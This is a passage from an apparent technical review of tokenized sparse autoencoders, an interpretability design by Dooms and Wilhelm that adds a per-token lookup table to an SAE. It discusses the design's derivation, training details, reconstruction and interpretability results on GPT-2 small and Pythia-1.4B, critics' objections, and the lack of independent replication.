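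The encoder still receives (3, 2), so if the dictionary has a "recipe" latent, that latent still gets the higher score and takes the slot. The reconstruction becomes (9, 1), which is worse than the table alone. Gradient descent will lower that latent's score because firing now raises the error. The table therefore removes the benefit of token latents but doesn't block them, and the encoder still has to learn to ignore whatever the table supplies.

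### Training the table and the dictionary together

When both train at once, the best row for a given dictionary is

$$w_t = \mathbb{E}\big[x - b_{dec} - W_{dec} f(x) \,\big|\, t\big]$$

which is the mean of what the dictionary leaves over on that token. If a latent already reconstructs "recipe", little remains for the row. In fact, the row and the latent could split the token's contribution in any proportion with the same squared error.

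With either L1 or TopK sparsity, the best solution keeps the constant part of each token in the lookup table. Suppose a latent fires with the same strength $c$ on every "recipe" and on nothing else. Moving its contribution, $c\,d_i$, into the table row for "recipe" leaves every reconstruction unchanged. It also lowers the L1 penalty by $\lambda c$ on each "recipe", or frees one slot under TopK. Gradient descent may not find this solution, especially with TopK, where the loss has no penalty term. If a latent and a row together already reconstruct "recipe" well, almost no gradient pushes the latent to stop firing on it, so the starting values are important.

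### Starting from unigram activations

Dooms and Wilhelm initialize each row from the token's unigram activation and report that this makes training much faster and the final result much better. The derivation above suggests starting from the token's mean activation over ordinary text instead. Dooms and Wilhelm mention that option in their forum post but say they did no rigorous comparison. They chose unigram activations because they expected them to be less noisy. Unigram activations also take little compute, since each row needs only one two-token prompt, while a good average for a rare token needs a lot of text.

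As in the census, putting BOS first keeps the token out of the abnormal first position. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* defines massive activations as extreme outliers in a few dimensions on a small number of tokens, and attention sinks as tokens that attract disproportionate attention whatever they mean. The two effects often fall on the same tokens, and the first token of a sequence is a typical place for both.

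*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a single direction accounts for 96.66% of the variance in a sample of about 9,800 tokens when first positions are included, and 3.89% when they are excluded. A table built from one-token prompts would mostly store that same outlier for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Most of the benefit of putting another token in front comes from moving the original token out of first position. Even a random token works far better than none, though BOS works best in Gemma models. In Pythia-1.4B, the other model on which Dooms and Wilhelm trained, the share only drops from 95.65% to 91.60%, so leaving out the first position solves less of the problem there.

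BOS has its own row in the lookup table. Nothing comes before BOS, so its activation is the same at the start of every sequence, and a single row can reproduce it exactly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to use at least one latent for it.

Training changes the rows, but they stay similar to the corresponding unigram activations, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91 according to a comment by Dooms and Wilhelm under the post. The trained rows are much better at identifying tokens. When Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the census's nearest-match test with trained rows, the closest row belonged to the prompt's actual last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10, compared with 77% and 35% for unigram activations. This is roughly what one would expect if training moves the rows toward averages over running text, because the test prompts are running text too.

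Rows for related tokens, such as "The" and " The", stay close together, and the median similarity between a row and its nearest neighbor is 0.89. Logan Riggs, who worked with Cunningham on the early sparse autoencoder paper, pointed out that this similarity can mislead people who trace how one latent affects another. If the rows for all the digits point the same way, a later latent that appears to read the row for " 9" is reading something general about numbers. He added that the same holds for any two decoder vectors that point the same way.

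### The balance parameter

Dooms and Wilhelm start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then responds to the same direction that it adds, and the dictionary roughly copies its input before any training. A table of unigram activations also approximates the input, so the two together would overshoot. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore divide the work with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $A(\mathrm{BOS}, t)$ for the unigram activation of $t$, the starting values are:

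$$W_{lookup}(t) = \alpha\, A(\mathrm{BOS}, t) \qquad\qquad W_{enc} = (1 - \alpha)\, W_{dec}^{\top}$$

They interpret $\alpha$ as a guess at how much of an activation comes from its token. Every value they tried gave better results than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and 0.5 worked well across all their experiments. In the forum post, Dooms and Wilhelm add that scaling the decoder instead would generally make no difference, and that they scale the encoder only because the notation is slightly simpler. The choice does matter if the sparse autoencoder forces its decoder vectors to length one, because that would cancel a scaling of the decoder.

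At 0.5, the table initially covers about half of a token's contribution. In the earlier estimate of a latent's saving, $p \cdot a^2$, halving $a$ cuts the saving to a quarter. The saving from the latent for "in" would fall from 8 to 2, which is still four times the 0.5 from the latent for legal text. So early in training the dictionary still gains from learning common tokens, and the table has to learn the rest of their contribution before latents do.

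To see where the balance goes, Dooms and Wilhelm measure how much of the original unigram activation each row contains at a given moment and average this over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{t} \frac{W_{original}(t) \cdot W_{lookup}(t)}{\lVert W_{original}(t) \rVert_2^2}$$

A row equal to half its unigram activation scores 0.5. $W_{original}$ is defined as the table at the start of training, but the reported values only make sense if it is the unigram activations before scaling by $\alpha$. In GPT-2 small, the measure was about 0.6 for layer 5 and 0.5 for layer 11 at the end of training. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 0.45 in the middle layers, with 0.43 at layer 16, and about 0.4 in later layers. The decline with depth fits the census, in which the last token became harder to identify in later layers.

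I wouldn't read these numbers as the share of token information that the table holds. Unigram activations have a large common component, which $b_{dec}$ can supply as well as the rows can. The final balance also depends on the starting $\alpha$. Dooms and Wilhelm describe one run that settled near 0.3 and another, differing only in its starting $\alpha$, that rose to about 0.5 and had a better loss. They conclude that the autoencoder struggles to find a good balance by itself, as one would expect when the row and the latents can split a token between them in many ways.

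### A higher learning rate for the table

The sparse autoencoder uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001. Dooms and Wilhelm set the table's learning rate as high as 0.01, a hundred times the sparse autoencoder's rate, because each row is updated only when its token appears. Their rule of thumb is to multiply the sparse autoencoder's rate by L0. With $k = 30$, each activation updates 30 latents but only one row, so the table's rate should be 30 times higher. They found that even higher rates worked better, and suggest this is because rows are more stable to train, dead latents leave more updates for the live ones, and token frequencies are uneven.

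The update counts suggest a simpler reason. With $k = 30$, a batch of 4,096 activations makes 122,880 latent updates, or 10 for each of the 12,288 latents. The table gets 4,096 updates spread over 50,257 rows, about 0.08 per row. The ratio is roughly 123, because each activation updates 30 latents but only one row, and the table has about four times as many rows as the dictionary has latents. That is close to the factor of 100 found by experiment. It's only a rough guide, since Adam adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients.

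Token frequencies also vary widely around the average. A token that makes up 2% of the text appears about 80 times per batch, while one that occurs once in 50,000 tokens appears about once every 12 batches. Dooms and Wilhelm used PyTorch, which can adjust the learning rate of each row to its token's frequency, but they didn't try this.

The table's rows need to be trained. In one series of runs, a bug kept the table at its starting values, and Dooms, posting as tdooms, called the resulting autoencoders "quite suboptimal".

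### Labels, memory and time

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on activations that have been collected in a large buffer and shuffled, so that neighboring positions from one text don't end up together in a batch. Dooms and Wilhelm's buffer holds 128,000 activations. Most training code discards the tokens at this stage because an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't use them. A tokenized SAE uses each activation's token ID to find the right row of the lookup table, so the buffer has to store the ID too. This adds only one integer to the 768 numbers in each activation.

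Reconstruction is more awkward. Measuring added cross-entropy requires swapping reconstructions into the running model, and the code that does this now needs the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm note that TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of work, discards that information, so researchers have to pass it along themselves. They call this probably the most cumbersome change.

Memory is the largest cost. For GPT-2 small the sizes are:

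| Part | Calculation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder, 12,288 latents | 2 × 12,288 × 768 | 18.9 million |
| Lookup table | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million |
| Both together | | 57.5 million |

The tokenized version is about three times as large as the ordinary one, which matches Dooms and Wilhelm's forum post. In their paper, they write that memory doubles "for common SAE sizes". Both statements can be true if the paper is referring to larger dictionaries. A dictionary with 24,576 latents, the size of RES-JB, stores 37.7 million numbers, so adding the table almost exactly doubles it.

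At four bytes per number, the tokenized SAE for one layer takes about 230 megabytes, and twelve layers come close to the 3 gigabytes that Dooms and Wilhelm give for a whole GPT-2 suite. They don't consider this a problem, but the table grows with the vocabulary. Each row of the table takes half the memory of a latent, which needs both an encoder row and a decoder vector, so a table for Gemma's 256,000 tokens takes as much memory as 128,000 extra latents.

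Keeping rows only for the most common tokens would save memory. Dooms and Wilhelm expect that the top half of the vocabulary would be enough, but they haven't tested this. Tokens without a row would go through the autoencoder in the ordinary way. The loss would probably rise little, since rare tokens contribute little to it, but RES-JB reconstructs those tokens worst.

The lookup table adds little training time. For each activation, the encoder multiplies and sums about 9.4 million pairs of numbers, while the lookup only reads 768 numbers and adds them. Dooms and Wilhelm measured a 3% to 5% increase in training time. The 5% figure comes from a GTX 4080, a consumer graphics card, and excludes the time to collect activations.

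### Should the encoder also lose the token?

Riggs proposed a change to the encoder under the forum post. The encoder receives the whole activation, but the latents only have to reconstruct what remains after the row. It would be simpler, he argued, to subtract the row first:

$$f(x_t) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x_t - b_{dec} - W_{lookup}(t))\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation rule, and the decoder is unchanged. In the toy example, the encoder would receive (0, 2) for "recipe" in the cookbook, so the "recipe" latent would score zero and couldn't take the slot.

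Subtraction would also help latents that only partly overlap with the token's direction. Suppose the latent for literal uses had an encoder row of (0.6, 0.8). Without subtraction, it scores $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 3.4$ on "recipe" in the cookbook. On "judge" in the court report, where the centered activation is (−3, 2), it scores −0.2 and doesn't fire, although both words are used literally. No single threshold in $b_{enc}$ can correct an offset that differs from token to token. After subtraction, the latent scores 1.6 on both words.

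Dooms, posting as tdooms, replied that the idea had been to let the encoder use the full information to predict latents better, but that subtraction was worth trying. *Tokenized SAEs* does not test it. A drawback of subtraction is that computing latent activations would require the token labels and the table, whereas the original design requires neither.

Some of Dooms and Wilhelm's earlier autoencoders removed the unigram directions from the encoder completely. This made some latents harder to interpret. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on " Golden", " Gate" and " Bridge" separately, each time because of the token together with the text before it. Without the unigram directions, latents of this kind tended not to fire directly on those tokens. The current token is often part of the evidence for a concept, and an encoder that can't detect " Gate" has to detect the bridge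 from information about " Golden" in the activation.

This result doesn't rule out Riggs's version. Subtracting a token's row removes only a constant for that token. If the activation at " Gate" is different after " Golden" than after "garden", the subtraction preserves that difference, including any part along the token's own direction, which removing the direction would delete. A test on GPT-2 small would take little compute and could show whether enough of the difference remains for the Golden Gate Bridge latent to fire.

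### Tables for more than single tokens

The derivation also works for a table whose rows stand for something other than single tokens. Any label that can be read off the text could index the table, and each row would learn the mean of whatever the other parts of the autoencoder leave over. N-grams are the obvious extension, given how many RES-JB latents fire on common pairs. A full bigram table for GPT-2 would have 2.5 billion rows and take up nearly 8 terabytes per layer, so a practical table would have to leave most pairs out. A table for the 212,000 common n-grams from the census would need only about 650 megabytes. Dooms and Wilhelm regard this extension as mostly an engineering problem, but they haven't built it, and their project page still lists it as future work.

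The other extension replaces tokens with latents from an earlier layer. This would address the case that Feucht and colleagues found, where the token is a poor unit of meaning. The row for "astern" is an average over every text containing that token, and most of those texts may have nothing to do with "northeastern". A latent from an earlier layer could stand for the whole word. Dooms, again as tdooms, suggested finding such units with a very sparse autoencoder at layer 1 or 2. Autoencoders at later layers would share its encoder, so each would need only a new table. He also imagined repeating the step at every layer, with each autoencoder adding its latents to a common pool, so that researchers could follow one latent through the network. This is also untried.

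The table may also be unsuitable for some parts of the model. It works on the residual stream because the token's embedding is there from the start. An attention layer's output consists mostly of information from other positions, so there is less reason to expect a large fixed contribution from the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm list attention layers, MLP layers (which process each position separately) and transcoders among the possible weaknesses of the method, but say only that these are outside the scope of their work.

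### Similar tables in other designs

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of an MLP layer from its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a dense path beside the dictionary:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\, x + b_2$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ handles the part of the layer's output that is a linear function of its input, and the sparse latents handle the rest. According to the paper, this improves the approximation without lowering interpretability scores. The lookup table is also a linear map, but it is applied to the token's identity instead of the activation. $W_{skip}$ would be useless in a sparse autoencoder, because the input and the target are the same vector, so it could copy the input and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. A lookup table can't copy the input, because its output depends only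 on the token.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers use a bigram table for much the same reason as Dooms and Wilhelm. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can trace the whole mechanism behind a simple behavior, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

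Gao, Rajaram and colleagues add a dense matrix to their sparse network, with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. The model adds the current token's row to the logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Without the network, training would make each row the log probabilities of the next token given the current one, up to a constant. A transformer without layers can learn the same information. They explain that with this matrix, the sparse weights don't have to memorize bigram frequencies, and that a dense component is acceptable because its meaning is so simple. The matrix also lowers the model's prediction loss.

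*L$^3$* (2026) puts token-indexed tables inside the layers of a language model, for speed rather than interpretability. Each token has a set of stored vectors, and the model's current activation determines how to combine them, so the result depends on context, unlike a lookup with a single row per token. A tokenized SAE with several rows per token would be more accurate for the same reason, but someone would have to interpret each row, as with any latent.

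In both of these models the table is part of the network from the start of training, so the network certainly uses it. GPT-2 has no such table beyond its embeddings. Adding one to the sparse autoencoder assumes that a fixed vector per token describes part of what GPT-2 computes at layer 8.

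## What the lookup table gained in tests

Almost everything known about how well tokenized SAEs work comes from Dooms and Wilhelm's own experiments on GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia-1.4B. Their reconstruction results clearly favor the lookup table, but they have less evidence that the remaining latents became more interesting. Nobody seems to have published the comparison critics most wanted, between a tokenized SAE and an ordinary one with the same total number of vectors.

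### Reconstruction on GPT-2 small

The largest comparison uses layer 8, the same layer as the census. Dooms and Wilhelm trained ReLU, TopK and gated sparse autoencoders, along with ReLU and TopK versions that had a lookup table. The gated design, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, uses separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires. All the dictionaries had 12,288 latents and were trained on about 300 million tokens, by which point the scores had nearly stopped improving.

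Each design was tested at several sparsity levels and its error plotted against L0, because in a comparison of just two dictionaries, one might have a lower error simply because it uses more latents. On these plots, the tokenized versions reach the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Where an ordinary dictionary needs 40 latents per token, a tokenized one would need 30. The table also adds a vector at every position, which L0 doesn't include. Counting it raises the 30 to 31 and lowers the saving to about 22%, so the extra vector explains little of the gain.

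The tokenized versions also keep working at very low L0. This fits the idea that representing token identity uses up active latents. If a dictionary uses three latents for the current token, they make up 30% of its active latents at $k = 10$ but only 5% at $k = 60$.

Dooms and Wilhelm deliberately kept the training simple and left out the usual techniques for reviving dead latents. They did this for SAEs both with and without the lookup table, so the two were treated equally, but their TopK baseline is weaker than the one Gao and colleagues recommend, which includes such a technique.

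One curve on the plot shows a ReLU version whose lookup table was mistakenly left at its starting values throughout training. The mistake may extend to other runs. In a comment under the Dooms and Wilhelm forum post, Wilhelm describes three folders of released autoencoders whose tables stayed fixed at twice the unigram activations. One folder is called "pareto-sweep", and a Pareto plot shows error against sparsity, as this plot does. If that folder contains the autoencoders behind the layer 8 comparison, the TopK versions also had frozen tables, and the 25% is probably too low, since trained tables do better.

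The lookup tables worked in Dooms and Wilhelm's second set of GPT-2 runs. They trained an ordinary and a tokenized TopK dictionary for each of layers 5 to 11, with $k = 30$ and about 250 million tokens. The tokenized dictionary had lower added cross-entropy and normalized error at every layer. They report these results only in a chart, where the advantage doesn't visibly shrink with depth. The lack of a decline is a little surprising, since bare activations identify the last token much less reliably in later layers. But trained rows still identify it well at layer 10, so a token's average activation remains informative there.

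### Pythia-1.4B

The worry about depth is more serious in larger models, where more layers have had a chance to rewrite the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore trained TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and $k = 50$ at three layers of Pythia-1.4B. The added cross-entropy was:

| Layer | TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
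| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

At layer 12, replacing the activation with the ordinary reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, while the tokenized reconstruction raises it by 4.5%. The absolute gain stays near 0.03 at all three layers, but the relative gain roughly halves by layer 20 because both dictionaries do much worse there.

Because compute was limited, these dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, compared with 250 to 300 million for the GPT-2 ones. A comparison this early in training favors the design that learns faster, and the tokenized one starts with a table of real activations. Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign that the baseline was catching up, though it might have done so later in a full run. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, but the table seems to help in a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 small.

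### Six to ten times faster

Dooms and Wilhelm consider training speed the main advantage of the design. They measured how early in training the tokenized dictionary first matched the final score of an ordinary TopK dictionary. On GPT-2 small, it did so 6 to 10 times faster, depending on the layer, with larger speed-ups in deeper layers. A competitive dictionary therefore trains in minutes on a consumer graphics card, and training one for every layer takes less than an hour. Their project page also shows a speed-up for Pythia-1.4B.

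This way of measuring speed also makes a dictionary with a lower final error look faster. Suppose the ordinary dictionary's error after $t$ million tokens is $0.20 + 2/t$, and the tokenized one's is $0.18 + 2/t$. They learn at the same rate, but the tokenized one's final error is about 10% lower. The ordinary dictionary's error after 250 million tokens is 0.208, which the tokenized one reached after 71 million, so the tokenized one would count as 3.5 times faster. The speed-up and the better reconstruction are therefore partly the same result, not two separate pieces of evidence.

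Some of the speed-up probably reflects faster learning, because the table starts with information that an ordinary dictionary has to learn by gradient descent. Filling the table takes very little compute by comparison. The measured speed-up may even understate the gain because of the learning-rate schedule. The rate falls toward zero over a run, and the small steps at the end usually improve the score, but the tokenized version matched the baseline's final score while its own steps were still large.

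Training speed matters most to researchers who need many dictionaries, for example to follow a computation through every layer of a model. Someone who trains one dictionary and studies it for months will care far more about the quality of its latents than about training time.

### What the latents respond to

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better latents. To check whether the token latents had gone, Dooms and Wilhelm repeated their bare-token test on the tokenized dictionaries from the layer 8 comparison, again counting only strong responses (an activation above 5 in the original test). Fewer than 5% of the latents in each dictionary responded to any single token.

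The corresponding figure for RES-JB was 76%, but no threshold was stated for it, and Bloom trained RES-JB with different settings. The threshold of 5 may also favor the tokenized dictionaries, because their latents have less left to reconstruct and so may fire more weakly in general. Dead latents lower the figure too, because they never fire. If half of a dictionary's latents were dead, 5% of all latents would be 10% of the live ones.

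The design almost guarantees this result. Each token's row in the table stays close to the token's bare activation, so a latent that fired on the bare token would mostly repeat what the table had already supplied. The low count of such latents shows that the encoder learned to ignore what the table provides, which wasn't certain in advance because the encoder still receives the whole activation. The count shows little about what the latents do instead.

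In a second test, which needs no threshold, Dooms and Wilhelm found the highest cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and any unigram activation. The similarities were much lower in the tokenized dictionary than in an ordinary TopK dictionary with the same training. Even true token latents reach only about 0.4 when their decoder vectors are used instead. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to latents that cover related tokens, such as "cat" and "Cat", whose activations have a similarity of 0.5 to 0.8. That can't fully explain the low score, because a vector halfway between two vectors with a similarity of 0.5 has a similarity of about 0.87 to each. Another likely reason is that unigram activations share a large common component, which $b_{dec}$ supplies and the decoder vectors can leave out.

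The suffix test measures more directly how much context a latent needs. For each latent with a maximum activation above 10, the researchers took the prompt on which it fired most strongly and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, adding one token at a time. They recorded the shortest ending that made the latent fire at all and the shortest that brought it to 90% of its maximum. Suppose a latent's strongest example ends in "out of work due to injury". If "injury" alone brings the latent to 90%, it scores 1 and is probably a token latent. If it needs "work due to injury", it scores 4.

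At layers 5 and 10, the ordinary dictionary had more latents with a score of 1, and the tokenized one had more at nearly every score above 2. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that losing token latents made room for latents that need more context. They don't claim this for a score of 2, where latents for common word pairs would appear. Short endings made every latent fire at layer 5, but some latents at layer 10 needed longer ones.

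A latent can score high without tracking meaning, though. One of the tokenized latents fires only when the current token has appeared earlier in the prompt. It would score high if the earlier copy was far back, although repetition is a fairly simple pattern. Shortening the prompt also moves the last token closer to BOS, which affects latents that depend on position. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that specific final tokens, position and repetition can all distort the measure.

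They also list what the first 25 latents of the tokenized TopK dictionary respond to. The list is subjective, but they took the latents in index order, so they didn't pick the best ones:

| Type of latent | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | a letter in a Polish word | 4 |
| Pair of tokens | "shown that", "found that"; a number and "feet" | 5 |
| Token or phrase near punctuation | "If" after a punctuation mark | 3 |
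| Short phrase with a theme | defense | 2 |
| Pattern with a gap | "to", any token, then "and" | 2 |
| Repetition or sequence | a token seen earlier in the prompt | 2 |
| Theme of the whole text | movie storylines | 1 |
| Weak activations only | none | 4 |
| Unknown | none | 2 |

Sixteen of the 25 latents respond to a few neighboring tokens, and only one follows the theme of a text. Most of these are contextual latents by the definition used here, because they need at least one earlier token. By contrast, 13 of the 21 latents in the RES-JB sample were token latents. Still, much of the capacity that the lookup table freed seems to have gone to word pairs and short phrases. If one regards those as uninteresting too, Dooms and Wilhelm's n-gram table would be the natural next step.

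A search for richer latents turned up several. One fires on the full names of famous people, particularly politicians, another on amounts of money, and another on the object of "keep", as in "keep you warm". Some of the chosen examples are still token latents, such as latent 3673, which fires on "board", " Board", " Commission" and " Council".

### Blind ratings

Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents by hand from each of five layer 8 dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary a latent came from. They used two five-point scales that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had published in June 2024. Consistency is 5 if every example fits a clear pattern and 1 if there is no discernible pattern. Complexity is 1 for a single token, 2 for a single word in several spellings or languages, 3 for a phrase, category or sentence structure, 4 for high-level structure such as return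 statements in code, and 5 for a rich theme across diverse contexts, such as feelings of togetherness. The averages were:

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Adding a lookup table raised complexity from 1.1 to 2.9 for the ReLU design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK. Consistency rose for TopK and fell slightly for ReLU. A complexity of 3 corresponds to phrases and categories, which agrees with the list of 25.

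The ReLU baseline scored strangely low, averaging 1.1 over 20 latents, which means that about 18 of them got the lowest possible score. RES-JB is also a ReLU dictionary, and it scored 2.5 even though the census found it full of token latents. It isn't a clean control, because it has twice as many latents and a different training setup, but its score suggests that much of the jump from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from the weak baseline. Compared with RES-JB, the tokenized dictionaries gain only 0.4 to 0.5.

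Samples of 20 are also small. If the scores in one dictionary typically differ from their average by about one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.32. The TopK gain in complexity is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.5 lead over RES-JB is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Anthropic's team scored 100 latents on these scales to compare ReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries and found no discernible difference between them. They warn that a couple of unintelligible latents can shift the average consistency score considerably. They also hid each latent's weakest activations from the raters, because these look different in TopK and gated dictionaries and would have revealed the design. Dooms and Wilhelm don't mention such a precaution. Since they did the rating themselves and expected the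 tokenized dictionaries to have few single-token latents, they could also have guessed from a latent's content which kind of dictionary it came from.

The paper describes its ratings as preliminary and advises readers to treat them cautiously. The rated ReLU dictionary with a lookup table may also be the one whose table never trained.

### Fifty thousand extra vectors

A commenter on the forum post raised what I think is the strongest objection to the reconstruction results. The table gives the autoencoder about 50,000 more vectors to build reconstructions from. Larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better, so the improvement might come from the extra vectors and have nothing to do with tokens.

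For GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 12,288 latents and a table of 50,257 rows make 62,545 vectors. An ordinary dictionary with that many latents would have an expansion factor of about 81, compared with 16 in the published tests. Since a table row takes half the memory of a latent, an ordinary dictionary using the same memory would have about 37,000 latents, an expansion factor of about 49.

Dooms and Wilhelm had trained larger baselines, up to an expansion factor of 64, and Dooms replied that a tokenized SAE with an expansion factor of 8 beats an ordinary one with 64. The two sides of that comparison are:

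| | Tokenized, factor 8 | Ordinary, factor 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,144 | 49,152 |
| Table rows | 50,257 | 0 |
| Total vectors | 56,401 | 49,152 |
| Numbers stored | 48 million | 75 million |

The tokenized SAE has about 15% more vectors but stores a third fewer numbers. It also did better even though a bug kept the tables in this series of runs at their starting values. This is good evidence that the table does something extra latents alone don't, at least early in training.

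However, the runs lasted only 130 million tokens, and the large ordinary dictionary was improving slightly faster near the end. Large dictionaries need more training. They are also prone to dead latents, so some of the 49,152 latents may have been inactive. The commenter pointed out that a fair test might need to revive dead latents so that both sides have a similar number of live ones.

The ordinary dictionaries had also learned part of the table on their own. In the dictionary with a factor of 64, about 25% of the latents resembled a row of the trained table, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9. That is about 12,000 latents, as many as Dooms and Wilhelm's whole standard dictionary has. The share was higher in smaller dictionaries, at up to 66%, which suggests that a large enough dictionary can represent the tokens and still have most of its latents left for other things.

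Logan Riggs proposed an experiment that would answer the objection more directly. It would train two dictionaries on 300 million tokens each, an ordinary one with an expansion factor of 80 and $k = 30$, and a tokenized one with a factor of 8 and $k = 29$. The lower $k$ makes up for the extra vector from the table. (Riggs gives the size of the ordinary dictionary as 56,000 latents, but a factor of 80 would give 61,440.) If the tokenized SAE did better, he would consider that a solid argument for using the design. If they tied, the tokenized SAE would still train faster and include 50,000 vectors that need no interpretation. If it did worse, assigning one fixed vector to each token would be a bad assumption, since an ordinary dictionary can share latents between tokens.

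Dooms called this a completely fair suggestion and said he would look into it. Another comment in the thread points out that a table row isn't equivalent to a latent, because a row is either on or off. A latent for "recipe" can fire at 3 in one sentence and 7 in another, but the row always contributes the same vector, so counting each row as a full latent overstates what the table can do. The table does have two advantages over ordinary latents, since it always picks the correct row and never has to compete for one of the $k$ slots.

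The matched experiment doesn't seem to have been run, or at least its results haven't appeared. *All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects Dooms's forum comments, contains the promise but no follow-up, as does a copy of the comments from August 2026. The project page doesn't report a result either.

### Dead latents

Tokenized SAEs tend to have more dead latents than ordinary ones, ranging from almost the same number as an ordinary TopK dictionary to twice as many, depending on the run. In the GPT-2 dictionaries for layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the latents were dead, with the highest share in the earliest layers. At 50%, a dictionary with 12,288 latents has about 6,100 in use.

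Dooms and Wilhelm hadn't determined the cause of the dead latents beyond what they call the obvious one, presumably that the table leaves less for the latents to do. The pattern across layers fits this, since the table keeps more of the unigram activations at layer 5 than at layer 11, and more latents die where it keeps more. If so, some dead latents are harmless surplus. But layer 5 still has plenty of contextual information to represent, so a dictionary that leaves half its latents unused is wasting capacity that the table was supposed to free.

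Dead latents are easy to find in these dictionaries because their encoder and decoder vectors stay close together. Each latent starts with the two vectors pointing the same way, and training pulls them apart only if the latent fires, since a latent that never fires gets no gradient. Dooms and Wilhelm found a separate group of latents whose encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity around 0.9. Nearly all of these latents had a maximum activation below 3 and were rarely in the top 30 on any token. They hardly resembled any RES-JB latent, and Dooms and Wilhelm often couldn't interpret their activations when inspecting them by hand.

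The standard remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an extra loss term from Gao and colleagues that trains those latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Dooms and Wilhelm hadn't tried it, but they expected that fixing dead latents would improve both training time and final loss. AuxK would also help ordinary TopK dictionaries, so it might widen or narrow the gap between them and dictionaries with a lookup table.

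### Larger models and wider dictionaries

Dooms and Wilhelm list four objections to their own design, the first being that a token's contribution may matter less in larger models and deeper layers. They answer that it remains prominent even in the later layers of Gemma 2B. They base this on the similarity tests from the census, and report results for trained tokenized SAEs only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. The shrinking relative gain in Pythia suggests that the objection is partly right, although the table still helped at layer 20.

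The second objection is that a wide dictionary has enough latents that wasting some on tokens matters little. In 2024, Dooms and Wilhelm answered that most researchers were still using dictionaries of about 25,000 latents and would not soon have the compute for millions. That answer is weaker now. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents that fits on a single GPU because the training stores its numbers at lower precision. The experiments used one layer each of two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B.

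A dictionary of that size could give each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens its own latent and still have almost 800,000 left, so the table would save few latents that the dictionary needs for other features. It would still save active slots, because an ordinary dictionary has to use at least one latent for the token at every position, however wide it is. But at $k = 30$, one slot is only about 3% of the total, whereas the measured saving on GPT-2 is 25%. I therefore guess that the benefit shrinks as dictionaries get wider and a single latent can do what used to take several. The best evidence against this is that the table still did better in the comparison with the factor-64 dictionary, but those runs were short.

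The third objection is that a lookup table imposes the researchers' own assumption about what the activations contain. Dooms and Wilhelm reply that constraints are good for interpretability and that they don't think they are cheating any metrics. They also expect the table to prevent a confusing kind of feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns separate latents for tokens in context, such as "the" in mathematical text. They hadn't tested this, and it isn't obvious, because the row for "the" covers only the average over all contexts. The dictionary still has to represent the difference between "the" in a proof and "the" in a novel. One general latent can do this if mathematical text shifts every token's activation in the same way, but if it shifts "the" differently from other tokens, a latent for "the" in mathematical text still lowers the loss.

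Their only answer to the last objection, that the method may not work outside the residual stream, is that this was beyond the scope of their work.

### Replication and uptake

As of October 2026, no independent replication of the main results seems to exist. The closest thing is a forum follow-up whose author trained tokenized SAEs on GPT-2 with six ways of filling the initial table. It shows that other people can train the design and confirms that the starting table affects the final error, but it doesn't test whether tokenized SAEs beat ordinary ones, because it only compares them with one another.

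No public scores on *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, have turned up either. It would be a useful test because it goes beyond the authors' own metrics and runs different designs through the same evaluation code. It excludes BOS from all evaluations, so a tokenized SAE would get no credit for reconstructing that token exactly.

Dooms and Wilhelm described their released autoencoders as a proof of concept and probably undertrained, and said they wanted to gauge interest before training a proper set. The project page shows no such set, and no one else has publicly released a suite of dictionaries with a lookup table.

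Recent work on sparse autoencoders takes other approaches. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the ordinary decoder, with one bias vector for all tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) addresses the same complaint as Dooms and Wilhelm, that sparse autoencoders favor surface-level features. Its baselines for existing designs are BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE, which encourages neighboring tokens to have similar codes.

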